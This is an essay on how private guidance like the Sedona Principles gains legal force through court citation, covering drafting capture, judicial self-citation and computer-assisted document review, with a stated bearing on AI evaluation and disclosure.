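# How practitioner-drafted guidance gains legal force through the courts, and what this means for AI evaluation and disclosure

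## What it means for guidance to bind without being law

Practitioner-drafted guidance is advice on good practice written by people who work in a field but have no power to make law. Lawyers write it about handling evidence, and engineers about machine safety. Most of it is used only within the profession, but some reaches the courts. Once enough judges have cited a document, lawyers begin to treat it as the rule, even though no legislature enacted it.

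A federal trial judge in North Carolina must follow the rulings of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers that state, even when the judge thinks a ruling is wrong. By contrast, nothing obliged a federal trial judge in New York to follow the draft principles cited in the 2004 decision in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a dispute over a bank's electronic records. The draft came from the Sedona Conference, a private legal research institute. Withers (2020) recalls in *The Sedona Conference and Its Impact on E-Discovery* that very little case law on electronic records existed when the institute took up the subject a few years earlier. The draft gave judges something to cite.

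### Precedent and persuasive authority

American courts give weight to precedents, which are earlier decisions on the same legal question. How much weight depends on which court made the decision. The federal system has 94 district courts, which hold trials, with regional courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. *Which Court Is Binding* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer 2025), a handout for law students at Georgetown, explains that a decision binds another court only if it comes from a higher court whose territory covers the lower one. An appeals court also follows its own past decisions unless it has a good reason, beyond disagreeing with them, to depart from them.

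Everything else is persuasive authority, meaning a source that a court may follow because it is convincing but does not have to. An appeals court's ruling has only this status outside its own region. Textbooks, law review articles and the output of private working groups are also persuasive authority.

Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, distinguishes two ways a judge can use a "persuasive" source, and the difference matters a good deal for technical guidance. The judge may read the source's reasoning and agree with it, in which case it makes no difference who wrote it. Or the judge may doubt their own grasp of the subject and defer to a source that seems more expert, without being able to check it. Schauer's example of deference is a judge in one region who relies on the New York appeals court, or on a leading treatise, in a securities case. He suspects that deference is more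 common, because courts often write of the "weight of judicial opinion" and seldom explain what convinced them, though he concedes that nobody could realistically count the cases. He prefers to call these sources "optional".

If he is right, much of a technical document's authority depends on who drafted it and how. A judge who cannot evaluate the content has little else to judge it by, and a bias in the drafting can enter the ruling unnoticed.

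### Why discovery leaves room for outside guidance

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and information. The side asking for material is the requesting party, and the side producing it is the responding party. They argue about which files the responding party should have kept, how it should search them and who should pay. Under the federal rules, the judge weighs the need for the material against the cost and burden of producing it. This test leaves specific questions largely open, such as how many old backup tapes a company must restore.

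The trial judge resolves these arguments by issuing an order, which binds the parties to that lawsuit but creates no precedent. Wayne and colleagues write that district court decisions "never bind any other court". The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that such a decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case.

Appeals courts could fill the gap, since their rulings do bind, but discovery disputes seldom reach them. As Dorf (2009) explains in *Collateral Orders*, a party that objects to a ruling in the middle of a case must usually wait until the case is over to appeal, and by then it may have settled or won. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter* (2009) shows how firm this rule is. Norman Carpenter, a former shift supervisor, had sued Mohawk over his dismissal, and the trial judge ordered the company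 to hand over information about his meeting with its lawyer. Mohawk objected that no later appeal could restore the confidentiality of a conversation with counsel once it had been disclosed, but the justices held that the company still had to wait.

The justices did list some ways around the rule. A trial judge can certify an important legal question for early appeal, and in extraordinary circumstances an appeals court can issue a writ of mandamus, a direct command to the judge below. A party can also defy the order and accept the penalty, such as having disputed facts treated as established against it or part of its case struck out. These options are unattractive and unlikely to succeed, because trial judges have wide discretion over discovery. The justices quoted an appeals court's view that almost all early appeals from discovery orders would fail.

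The same practical question can therefore come up in many courtrooms for years without any court giving an answer that binds the others. Trial judges can look to one another's opinions, which they may ignore, and to whatever the profession has written on the question.

### Four routes to legal force

Guidance can acquire legal force when courts cite it repeatedly, use it as a benchmark for admitting expert evidence, or accept it as evidence of the standard of care in an injury suit, or when it is adopted by rule. A single document may gain force in more than one of these ways.

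Sources gain authority through repeated citation, in what Schauer calls an "informal, evolving, and scalar process", scalar meaning that it comes in degrees. Each citation uses a source and also signals to other lawyers that sources of this kind are acceptable. English courts once refused to hear citations to living legal writers. The House of Lords cited one in 1945, later courts hesitated a little less, and the prohibition faded. The *Handbook of Massachusetts Evidence* is an extreme example of this process. It is a privately written book, and the state's two appellate courts had cited it more than a thousand times by 2008. Schauer thinks that only a brave or foolhardy lawyer would argue a point of evidence there without addressing it.

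Each judge decides afresh whether to follow practitioner-drafted guidance. A lawyer who ignores it risks looking unprepared and losing the motion. In discovery, a responding party whose search fell short of well-known guidance will also find it harder to show that it acted reasonably. In principle, the guidance's effect is easy to undo. Any judge can decline to follow it, an appeals court can reject it for a whole region, and a new court rule can displace it. But the decisions citing it stay in the law reports, and the next lawyer to challenge it has to explain why the court should not follow them.

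**Expert evidence.** Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the trial judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The judge usually considers five factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
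- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards exist that control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

The list is flexible, and a method can pass without meeting every item on it. The party offering the expert must show that each of the rule's requirements is more likely than not satisfied. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*, a law firm's summary, reports that a 2023 amendment wrote this burden into the text of the rule.

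Guidance enters most directly through the factor on standards, and official rule-makers have left plenty of room for it. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, a participant in the drafting recalls having to refuse a request for an official note with detailed reliability requirements for forensic evidence, because the committee's notes may only explain changes to a rule's text. Someone outside the committee therefore has to write that detail.

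A party whose expert departs from accepted guidance risks losing the testimony, which can decide a case that depends on one expert. Often the consequence is milder. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Judge Bove, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the use of a DNA-matching program in a gun case. The court counted existing validation guidelines from forensic bodies in the program's favour. The defendant disputed some of the developer's statements about its compliance with one standard, and the court left that dispute for cross-examination. He also wanted the program to meet further standards from an engineering institute, but the court held that their absence was no legal ground for exclusion. In this case, the guidance helped the prosecution more than the defendant.

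Appeals courts review such rulings deferentially, so a reversal is hard to get. Changing the guidance itself can remove the effect faster. In 2024 another appeals court doubted a similar program, largely because of a draft report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. In the final report, the institute deleted the draft's concern about the lack of accepted criteria for difficult DNA mixtures. Bove cited the deletion as one reason to give the earlier decision no weight, although the final report still noted a shortage of public data for independent assessment.

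**The standard of care.** A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less care than the law expects, and a published standard is an obvious way to measure that. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides whether the defendant took enough care. The judge also decides beforehand whether the jury should hear about the standard. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance almost never decides a case in the defendant's favour, while noncompliance alone is rarely enough to lose one. The survey covered a fairly small number of cases and left out unreported decisions, and it cannot show how often companies settle because they fear how a jury would view noncompliance.

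If a defendant ignored a well-known standard, the other side's expert can easily argue that the defendant was careless, and if the jury agrees, the defendant must pay damages. The defendant can answer that the standard was meant for somebody else, addressed a different hazard, or appeared only after the accident. If the defendant did follow the standard, the injured person can still argue that an entire industry's custom may be careless, a point that courts take from the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*.

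**Adoption by rule.** A statute or court rule can name an outside document and give it legal effect. This is the only route by which guidance formally becomes part of the law, and a legislature, regulator or rules committee makes the choice once for everybody. Ontario's rules of civil procedure have referred expressly to the Canadian version of the Sedona principles since 2010, as Withers notes. Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by Hurwitz and Lu, an AI system that conforms to certain official standards is, by contrast, presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A company may choose not to follow the standards, but it must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

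The consequences a party risks by departing from the document thus depend on the wording of the rule that adopts it, and can range from a judge's displeasure to a ban on selling a product. A trial judge cannot undo the rule's effect by finding the document unconvincing; the rule-maker has to amend or repeal the rule, or a higher court has to strike it down. If a rule refers to a document "as amended from time to time", the private drafters can change what the law requires by publishing a new edition.

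### A change in risk and in the burden of argument

When people call guidance "binding through citation," they usually mean that departing from it has become riskier and that the burden of argument has shifted. At first, a lawyer who relies on the document has to persuade the judge that it deserves attention, but once many courts have cited it, the opposing lawyer has to explain why this case is different. The burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, does not change. The document is then a de facto standard, meaning that it is not law but parties who depart from it take a legal risk.

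Schauer argues that even a binding authority can give way to a stronger reason, so he would object that calling the Massachusetts handbook non-binding oversimplifies. He has a point about how lawyers behave. But a federal trial judge in North Carolina who disregards the Fourth Circuit makes a legal error that the Fourth Circuit can correct, while a judge who disregards a handbook does not make an error just by doing so. The difference matters most to a party with a good reason to depart from the handbook, because that party can still win.

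### Capture and ordinary participation

Who drafts guidance matters because private drafters can shift legal risk in this way. A rule-making process is captured when the parties whose conduct the rules should constrain control it, so that the result serves them. Capture requires both the control and the favorable result, so a demanding standard from a committee that a company dominates is not capture, and neither is a lenient standard from a committee that no company controlled.

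A drafting committee can include interested experts without being captured by them. Almost anyone competent to write about searching millions of documents learned to do it while working for a client, and a committee without such people would probably write bad guidance. The participants in the first Sedona drafting effort included lawyers from Ford and BP, the sort of large companies that usually face requests for documents. Withers, who writes as an insider, reports that the institute limits each sponsor to $10,000 a year and 2 percent of its income so that it never becomes "captive" to one group. These limits address financial influence, but they would not prevent a drafting team in which most members happened to represent the same kind of client. Such a team could write a text that favors those clients even if nobody had paid for it.

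Better evidence comes from asking who chose the drafters, who could block the text, whether outside criticism changed it, and whom the final wording favours compared with the previous law. Judges who defer to a document because they cannot evaluate it are poorly equipped to ask these questions.

The evidence on how guidance gains force and who benefits comes from electronic discovery in the United States and Ontario, the fire-investigation guide NFPA 921, validation guidelines for DNA-matching software, the American Law Institute's Restatements, and industry standards in injury suits. This evidence bears on whether similar guidance could come to govern what developers of advanced AI must test and disclose, and whether the leading developers would end up writing it.

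## The Sedona Principles and how courts began to cite them

The Sedona Conference began as a series of small legal seminars. Richard Braman, an antitrust lawyer from Minneapolis, moved to Arizona in 1997 and started holding them in Sedona, with places for 45 participants. At the 2001 seminar on complex litigation, the group discussed two papers about electronic documents. One was about making the losing party pay for digital discovery, and the other, by Jonathan Redgrave and Ted Hiser, had the phrase "Fishing in the Ocean" in its title. Withers recalls that participants wanted to do more. Legal academics were ignoring the subject, and most training came from consultants and vendors who did not address the legal questions directly.

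*The Sedona Principles* (The Sedona Conference, 2004) says in its preface that the collapse of Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen had shown how much the handling of electronic records mattered. It adds that organizations with large volumes of data had a pressing need for guidance because they did not know what they had to keep, and ordinary case law was unlikely to tell them soon enough.

### The first draft and its authors

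About thirty people, led by Redgrave, met in Phoenix in October 2002 and disagreed about what to write. Some wanted a how-to guide to e-mail, databases and backup tapes. Others wanted a set of papers in which each side stated its own position, and still others wanted to propose amendments to the federal rules. Braman mediated, and they settled on fourteen short principles, each followed by explanatory comments. The format resembles that of the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors, sets out judge-made law as numbered rules. The group published its draft for public comment on March 15, 2003.

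Principle 1 states a duty: organizations must preserve electronic documents that they can reasonably expect to be relevant to a lawsuit. Several of the others limit what that duty costs. Under Principle 5, nobody has to take every conceivable step to preserve data. Under Principle 8, a requesting party that wants the other side to search its backup tapes must show that its need outweighs the cost and disruption. Principle 13 moves the cost of retrieving hard-to-reach data to the requesting party unless there are special circumstances, and Principle 14 reserves sanctions for intentional or reckless failures. (Principle 6, on who chooses the search method, later caused the longest argument.)

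The 2004 edition lists everyone involved, with their employers and the meetings they attended. It lists 32 people as present in October 2002. Seven worked for large companies: two for Ford and one each for BASF, BP, Cooper Tire, DuPont and Verizon Wireless. Fifteen came from law firms, including four from Jones Day, and most of these firms defend companies. Seven were consultants or vendors. The other three attended as observers: Braman, retired magistrate judge John Carroll, and Withers, who then worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts.

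The steering committee was even narrower, with four lawyers, one each from BASF, Ford, BP and Jones Day, and the head of Electronic Evidence Discovery, a vendor. The project's three founding sponsors were Electronic Evidence Discovery, Jones Day and another large law firm, Mayer Brown. All five people credited on the title page as editors or technology adviser worked for one of these sponsors. Sedona's current caps on sponsorship would not have prevented the sponsors from supplying the editors.

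### What public comment changed

Between March and November 2003, the participants presented the draft at more than twenty events and collected suggestions. In a tribute printed in The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2018), Redgrave and a colleague write that Braman also recruited new members "from diverse backgrounds and perspectives" once the draft was out. The group met again in Santa Fe in October 2003 and issued the final text in January 2004.

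Most of the principles came through with small edits. Three changed in substance.

| Principle | Draft, March 2003 | Final text, January 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Once the responding party has shown that it acted reasonably, the requesting party must show that more effort is warranted. | The requesting party must show that the responding party's steps were inadequate. |
| 11 | A responding party may use search terms or samples to identify relevant files. | A responding party may satisfy its good-faith obligation to preserve and produce files by using such tools. |
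| 12 | Electronic documents normally include what the user intentionally entered and saved. | Nobody has to preserve or produce metadata (hidden information about a file, such as its editing history) unless it is material to the dispute, the parties agree or the court orders it. |

All three changes favor responding parties. The clearest example is Principle 7, whose draft required a company to show that it had behaved reasonably before the burden moved to its opponent. Outside comment altered the text but did not correct the tilt toward responding parties that one would expect from the list of drafters. The published record does not show who asked for the changes.

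Later editions reversed some of these positions. In The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2017), Principle 12 no longer excuses parties from producing metadata. Under Principle 13, the responding party ordinarily pays its own costs, which do not automatically shift to the requesting party when data is hard to reach. Principle 7 still puts the burden of proof on the requesting party.

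### Zubulake v. UBS Warburg

Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued her former employer, the bank UBS, for sex discrimination and retaliation. Some of the e-mails she needed survived only on backup tapes, which would be expensive for UBS to restore. The case went to Shira Scheindlin, a federal trial judge in Manhattan.

In May 2003, two months after the Sedona draft appeared, Scheindlin had to decide who should pay for the tapes. She divided electronic data into accessible data, such as active files, and inaccessible data, such as backup tapes and deleted or fragmented files. She concluded that a court should consider shifting costs to the requesting party only for inaccessible data. In a footnote, she observed that Principles 8 and 9 made a very similar distinction, but added that she did not endorse, or even agree with, all of the principles.

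Her ruling supports this. Under Principle 13, Zubulake would have paid for the tapes unless she could show special circumstances. Scheindlin instead began with the U.S. Supreme Court's presumption that the responding party pays, and warned that frequent cost-shifting would cripple discovery in discrimination cases. She ordered UBS to pay for restoring a sample of the tapes, and later to pay 75 percent of the cost of restoring others.

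The better-known ruling came in 2004. As Scheindlin recounts in *Opinion and Order*, her fifth written opinion in the case, UBS employees had deleted relevant e-mails after lawyers told them not to, and other e-mails reached Zubulake almost two years late. The opinion requires lawyers whose client expects a lawsuit to issue a "litigation hold" (an instruction to stop routine deletion), then speak directly to key employees and make sure that somebody secures the relevant backup tapes. Scheindlin also decided to tell the jury it could infer that the missing e-mails would have hurt UBS.

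She did not rely on Sedona for any of this. The law she applied was harsher than Principle 14, because the appeals court whose rulings bound her had held that ordinary negligence could be enough for sanctions. The difference did not affect the result, since she found that UBS had deleted the e-mails willfully.

Scheindlin mentions Sedona only in a postscript, where she writes that the American Bar Association and the Sedona Conference had provided "very useful guidance". She also mentions new treatises, local court rules, recent decisions and proposed amendments to the federal rules, and concludes that, with all this available, parties and their lawyers are "fully on notice" of their duties. Guidance begins to matter here because it makes it harder for a company that loses e-mails to plead that the subject is new, though Sedona was only one of several sources of that notice.

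The Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2004) cites the final January 2004 edition of the Principles in a footnote, although Withers and the third edition both state that it cited a draft. Scheindlin cited the draft in her May 2003 ruling, where she said she disagreed with parts of it.

The guidance soon began to draw on court opinions as well. The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles* (2005) left the fourteen principles unchanged but updated the comments to reflect new case law, including Scheindlin's 2004 opinion, so a lawyer who looked up either the opinion or the principles could now find the other.

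### The 2006 amendments to the federal rules

Withers, an insider, writes that the draft "heavily influenced" the committee that prepared the 2006 amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the first to deal specifically with electronic discovery. His claim is hard to test. The committee had begun looking into the subject before Sedona's working group existed, and it got plenty of other advice from three public hearings, 74 witnesses and 180 written submissions. The amendments took effect on December 1, 2006.

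The amendments have some overlap with the Sedona Principles. Under Principle 3, the parties should confer early about electronic documents, and the amended Rule 26(f) requires them to do so. The amendments also allow a party to hold back data from sources that are not reasonably accessible because of the burden or cost, which resembles Principle 8. But under the new rule the responding party must first prove that the source is inaccessible, while Principle 8 puts the burden on the requesting party. The new rule also resembles the line that Scheindlin had drawn in 2003. The committee could have taken the idea from Principle 8, from Scheindlin, or from practice.

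The influence of the new federal rules on the Sedona Principles is easier to document. In late 2006 the working group agreed to revise Principles 12 and 14 and rewrite nearly all of its comments, mainly to fit the rules. The rules gave judges binding text on the main questions, and the second edition of the Principles, published in 2007, explained and supplemented it.

### How Sedona drafts a commentary

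The drafting process became longer and more formal as the organization grew. By 2020 it had twelve working groups with more than 1,600 members. Anyone may apply to join, and 45 to 50 sponsors contribute each year alongside income from dues and events. Withers describes the steps for a commentary, Sedona's name for a consensus document of this kind:

1. A steering committee of six to twelve experts picks a topic, drawing on suggestions from members.
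2. Volunteers form a "brainstorming team" and write a detailed outline, which all members of the working group can comment on and discuss at a meeting.
3. If there is consensus to go on, the committee calls for volunteers again and assembles a smaller drafting team, in which every major group of stakeholders should have a place.
4. The drafting team circulates a first draft and presents it at the next meeting. This may happen several times.
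5. When the committee sees enough consensus, Sedona publishes the draft free of charge and takes public comments, usually for sixty days.
6. The drafting team considers the comments and sends a final text to the steering committee, which either approves it or, if much has changed, returns it to the members.

All this takes eighteen months at best. Sometimes the members never agree, and Sedona withdraws the project but leaves the public draft available.

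At Sedona events, participants may not quote or paraphrase one another outside the meeting. The rule is meant to let lawyers concede a point without an opponent repeating it later in court. As a result, outsiders can see who took part in drafting but not who argued for which sentence.

By the third edition, agreement had become hard to reach. A drafting team formed in 2010 but stalled the following year, and Sedona recruited a new team in 2013. At a meeting in 2015 "nothing close to consensus emerged", and the last disputed passage held up the text until January 2017. The final version came out that October, after a further round of public comment. The preface explains that consensus means compromises members can live with as general statements, even if they would argue for something different in a particular case, and does not require unanimity.

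Withers writes that the first edition came together quickly because the field was new and partisan positions had not hardened. Judging by the attendance list, another reason may be that few people in the room in 2002 sued large companies for a living. By the third edition, a plaintiffs' lawyer, William Butterfield, chaired the steering committee, and the final dispute was between members who mostly represented opposing sides in lawsuits where one party holds most of the documents. Both explanations are probably partly right, but quick agreement in a group like the first is weak evidence that the result was balanced.

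### The Cooperation Proclamation

Sedona's other widely cited document, the Cooperation Proclamation, did not go through this process. At a symposium in March 2007, Braman argued that opposing lawyers should cooperate in discovery, and the moderator, the law professor Arthur Miller, teased him about his "utopian notion". Braman then started a campaign that led to the Proclamation, a statement of fewer than 1,500 words. Withers describes it as the work of one person, although Redgrave and his co-author also credit Butterfield as an early architect.

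Sedona launched it at an online seminar in October 2008. One of the speakers was John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington. Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts, including many discovery disputes.

A week later another magistrate judge, Paul Grimm of Maryland, cited the Proclamation in *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services*. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Mancia v. Mayflower Textile Services Co*, 39 industrial-laundry workers had sued over unpaid overtime and illegal wage deductions. The dispute had nothing to do with electronic documents. The workers' lawyers had requested far too much in discovery, and the company's lawyers had responded with stock objections without specifics.

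*Mancia v. Mayflower Begins a Pilgrimage to the New World of Cooperation* (Losey, 2009) goes through the opinion in detail. Grimm found both sides at fault under Rule 26(g), which requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a discovery request or response. He told the lawyers to meet, work out a likely range of damages so they could judge how much discovery the case justified, and report back on what they still disputed. He could instead have treated the company's objections as waived and ordered it to produce everything. He based his order on the federal rules, but he also quoted the Proclamation as a promising effort to change how lawyers behave and wrote that the benefits would be "profound" if it succeeded.

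Losey collected the first twelve opinions to cite the Proclamation, all from its first year. In most of them, the judges used it to tell the lawyers what they expected, but by Losey's account they decided the cases on the federal rules, missed deadlines and their general power to manage a lawsuit. David Waxse, a magistrate judge in Kansas, directed the lawyers to read the document in a case that had 115 motions in the first year of litigation. Scheindlin cited it when the Securities and Exchange Commission handed a defendant 1.7 million documents without sorting them for him. She ordered the agency to identify some of the relevant files and negotiate a search for the rest. In Ohio, Michael Merz listed the Proclamation's six suggested methods but refused to hear the dispute because the parties had filed their motions four months after the discovery deadline.

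Still, Waxse and Scheindlin both backed that expectation with a warning that they would appoint a special master, an outside official who supervises discovery, if the lawyers could not agree.

The twelve opinions also show how one judge's citation led to others. Facciola cited Grimm's New York colleague Frank Maas, who had cited the Proclamation a month earlier. Marilyn Go in Brooklyn quoted it through Scheindlin. Esther Salas in New Jersey and Sally Shushan in Louisiana both relied on an opinion by Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, who had written that his court "strongly endorses" the Proclamation. Salas went further and called the Sedona Principles and commentaries "the leading authorities on electronic document retrieval and production". Nolan later opened her opinion in *Kleen Products LLC v. Packaging Corporation of America et al* with a passage from the Proclamation, ahead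 of any statute or precedent.

### Does the authority come from consensus?

Withers argues that the slow search for consensus gives Sedona's commentaries more weight than an ordinary paper, but the two best-known documents do not fit that account well. Scheindlin cited the Principles two months after the first draft, before the group had finished collecting comments. Grimm cited the Proclamation within a week, though it had not gone through a consensus process. Sedona published its full legal argument, *The Case for Cooperation* (The Sedona Conference 2009), only in the fall of the following year, after all twelve opinions were out.

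Part of the argument can still be defended. Grimm introduced Sedona to his readers as the body best known for the Principles, so the Proclamation probably benefited from the reputation of that earlier work. Its subject was also easier for judges to assess, since they need technical help to decide how a company should search its backup tapes but not to see that lawyers who talk to each other file fewer motions. In Schauer's terms, judges who cited the Proclamation were mostly agreeing with it and had little need to defer to it. They also had an interest in the lighter caseload that cooperation would bring.

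Still, the episode shows that a body with an established name can get a document into judicial opinions before outsiders have reviewed it.

The Proclamation has had less success in the formal rules. Braman wrote in it that courts see the discovery rules "as a mandate for counsel to act cooperatively". Yet *Courts and Cooperation* (Kessler, D'Ambra and Altman, 2017) points out that the word "cooperation" does not appear in the federal rules, and that the rules committee first used it in its explanatory notes in 2015. Redgrave and his co-author say that the Proclamation paved the way for those notes. If so, seven years of citations and the endorsement of more than 215 judges led to a mention of cooperation in the notes, but no new duty in the rules themselves.

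### How often courts cite them

As of 2020, by Withers's count, more than 150 published court decisions had cited the Principles, along with nearly 1,000 secondary sources such as articles and treatises. At least 64 reported decisions had cited the Proclamation. (Sedona also publishes annotated editions of the Principles, which collect opinions that agree or disagree with them. Those collections are no measure of how many courts have cited the Principles.)

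Courts have cited these documents relatively rarely, given their high reputation. The Principles averaged about nine published citations a year nationwide, while the Massachusetts evidence handbook had drawn far more from just two courts in one state. The Proclamation drew twelve citations in its first year and about five a year after that, a slower pace than Losey predicted when he called the first dozen "just the beginning".

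Published decisions undercount the Principles' effect because judges resolve many discovery disputes in short orders or from the bench, and a lawyer who follows the guidance may never have a dispute for a judge to resolve. But a citation can also mean very little. A count of citations includes opinions that mention the Principles only in passing, as well as the footnote in which Scheindlin declined to endorse them.

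A single citation by an appeals court can matter more than dozens by lower courts, because a principle becomes binding precedent in the appeals court's region if the court adopts it as part of its reason for deciding a case. Salas listed a 2008 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit as following the Principles.

### Why judges used the text

In 2003, a judge deciding a dispute about backup tapes had only a handful of trial court rulings to consult and no federal rule written for the problem. Scheindlin noted in her postscript that when the Zubulake case began, there was little guidance from judges, bar associations or academics. The Sedona Principles appeared while guidance was still scarce, before any competing handbooks.

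The format suited judicial opinions because a judge could quote one numbered sentence and use the comments only in hard cases. The 2004 edition includes an appendix that shows how to cite a single principle or comment, as one would cite a section of a Restatement.

Sedona also let individuals download the Principles for free and sent free copies of its journal to courthouses and public law libraries. The federal trial court in Philadelphia posts the 2017 principles on its website. A lawyer who finds them there will reasonably assume that the judges take them seriously, although the posting gives them no legal status.

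Sedona also writes directly for judges. *Resources for the Judiciary* (The Sedona Conference, 2014) advises them on managing electronic discovery at each stage of a case. Its editors, including Withers, state that the guide is "not intended to be authoritative". They then recommend the Principles as a text "considered to be" authoritative, in a list of publications they describe as unbiased. Two federal magistrate judges and three state judicial officers reviewed that edition. The next edition (The Sedona Conference, 2020) again names sitting judges as reviewers, including federal judges from Iowa, South Carolina and Texas.

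### Judges who cite work they helped to shape

Judges took part in Sedona's work from early on, and some of them later cited it. Scheindlin attended the October 2003 meeting on the draft as an observer and praised Sedona's guidance in her 2004 opinion. In a 2011 tribute, she called Braman a real friend. Facciola spoke at the launch of the Proclamation and cited it about two months later. Peck endorsed it in 2009 and later joined the drafting team for the third edition of the Principles. Grimm co-edited the 2020 book that includes Withers's history of Sedona.

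The objection is that such citations look like independent review of the text but are partly insiders approving their own work. A company or employee from outside the working group then has to argue about the text before a judge who belonged to the group. The rule against attribution prevents that litigant from finding out what the judge said in the meeting about the question in dispute.

Sedona's defenders can fairly reply that the organization publishes the names and affiliations of its participants. Judges also sit on the official committees that draft the federal rules, and few people think this disqualifies them from applying those rules. Judges' advice probably makes Sedona's guidance more workable. Those who took part were still free to depart from the text, as Scheindlin did in 2004 when she applied her appeals court's negligence standard. Judges in New Jersey, Ohio and Louisiana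 also cited the Proclamation within a year, and neither Withers nor Losey connects them with its drafting or launch.

The comparison with the official committees is the weakest part of this reply. The committees hold public hearings, and their proposals need the Supreme Court's approval and then go before Congress. Sedona's text reaches the courtroom without review by the Court or Congress, so the citing judge is often the first official to review it. If that judge helped to prepare the text, nobody independent has reviewed it. That is a reason to give the citation less weight as evidence that the guidance is sound, though it does not make the citation improper. The published totals do not separate citations by participants from the rest. A judge could largely address the problem by disclosing the connection in the opinion. Scheindlin did not mention in her postscript that she had attended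 the meeting in Santa Fe.

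## Sedona Principle 6 and the dispute over computer-assisted document review

Under Principle 6, the party that holds electronic records is "best situated to evaluate the procedures, methodologies, and technologies" for preserving and producing them. Read literally, the sentence only describes who knows most. A company usually knows better than its opponent where its e-mail is stored and which terms its staff use.

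In its comments to the third edition, The Sedona Conference turns this observation about knowledge into a rule about who decides how to search. Under Comment 6.b, which delayed the edition until January 2017, neither the requesting party nor the court should normally dictate the steps of a search in advance. The drafters compare a court order that does so to prior restraint, the censorship of speech before publication, which American constitutional law rarely allows. To investigate how the other side searched, which lawyers call "discovery on discovery", the requesting party normally needs either an agreement or "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" of a material failure.

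Principle 7 then requires the requesting party to prove that the responding party's steps were inadequate. So the responding party chooses the method, applies it, and can keep the details private until the requesting party finds evidence of a failure. Much of that evidence will be in documents the requesting party has never seen.

The comments do set some limits. A responding party cannot insist that its opponent propose search terms and then use the opponent's refusal to excuse its own poor search terms. If the opponent offers specific knowledge of the systems, as a former employee might, the responding party should consider it. The responding party also remains responsible for an inadequate search.

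Courts were citing Principle 6 well before these comments appeared. In 2009, a federal court in New Jersey wrote that the producing party could choose its method unless the parties had agreed otherwise or the opponent had objected in time. This choice mattered more once software could do much of the document review, because some methods found far more relevant documents than others.

### How computer-assisted review works

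In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first judicial opinion to approve computer-assisted review, Judge Peck (2012) justifies the method partly by the failings of older ones. He cites a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had experienced lawyers and paralegals search 40,000 documents about a rail accident. The searchers believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 percent. Reading every document is also imperfect, since human reviewers in another study he cites agreed with one another only about 70 to 75 percent of the time.

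In computer-assisted review, which older opinions call predictive coding, the software learns from examples. Senior lawyers label a first batch of documents, the seed set, as relevant or irrelevant. The software finds features that distinguish the two groups and scores every other document for relevance, often from 0 to 100. The lawyers check some of its suggestions and correct the mistakes, and the software scores the collection again. Once its predictions match the lawyers' judgments closely enough, they choose a cutoff score and leave the documents below it unread. Newer systems re-rank the documents throughout the review, a method called continuous active learning, so the seed set matters much less.

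Lawyers judge the result by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall and reduces precision. Peck relied on a 2011 article by the litigator Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack, who found that computer-assisted review could beat exhaustive manual review while people read only 1.9 percent of the documents. They also warned that such reviews vary in quality.

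### The search protocol in Da Silva Moore

Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination in pay and promotion. The parties had agreed to search employee accounts that held about three million e-mails. MSL wanted to use computer-assisted review, and the plaintiffs accepted the idea but objected to MSL's method.

MSL first offered to read and produce only the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest, at an estimated $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody could sensibly decide where to stop before seeing the results. In February 2012 he approved the following procedure:

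1. MSL's lawyers label a random sample of 2,399 e-mails from the whole collection, which gives a baseline for measuring recall and precision.
2. They build the seed set from keyword and other targeted searches, including 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords.
3. The software suggests further documents. In each of up to seven rounds, the lawyers check at least 500 of them and correct the labels. They may stop early if a round changes the number of documents predicted to be relevant by less than 5 percent and turns up no new highly relevant ones.
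4. They read a random sample of 2,399 documents from those the software has discarded, to see what it missed.
5. They read everything the software predicts to be relevant, then produce what is relevant and not legally privileged.

MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every unprivileged document its lawyers labeled while training the software, including the irrelevant ones. The plaintiffs could dispute a label and, if necessary, bring the dispute to Peck. He warned that he would order more rounds of training if the software was still producing odd results after the seventh.

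Peck gave five reasons for allowing the method: the parties' agreement to use it, the number of documents, the weakness of the alternatives, the need to keep costs in proportion, and MSL's openness. Only the last came from Sedona, and he linked it to the Cooperation Proclamation, which he had signed early on. He did not cite Principle 6. His handling of the case is hard to reconcile with the later Comment 6.b. At the first conference he told MSL, without making a formal ruling, that if it used the software it would have to hand over its seed set, and he later rejected the 40,000-document limit before anyone could have shown that a production was deficient.

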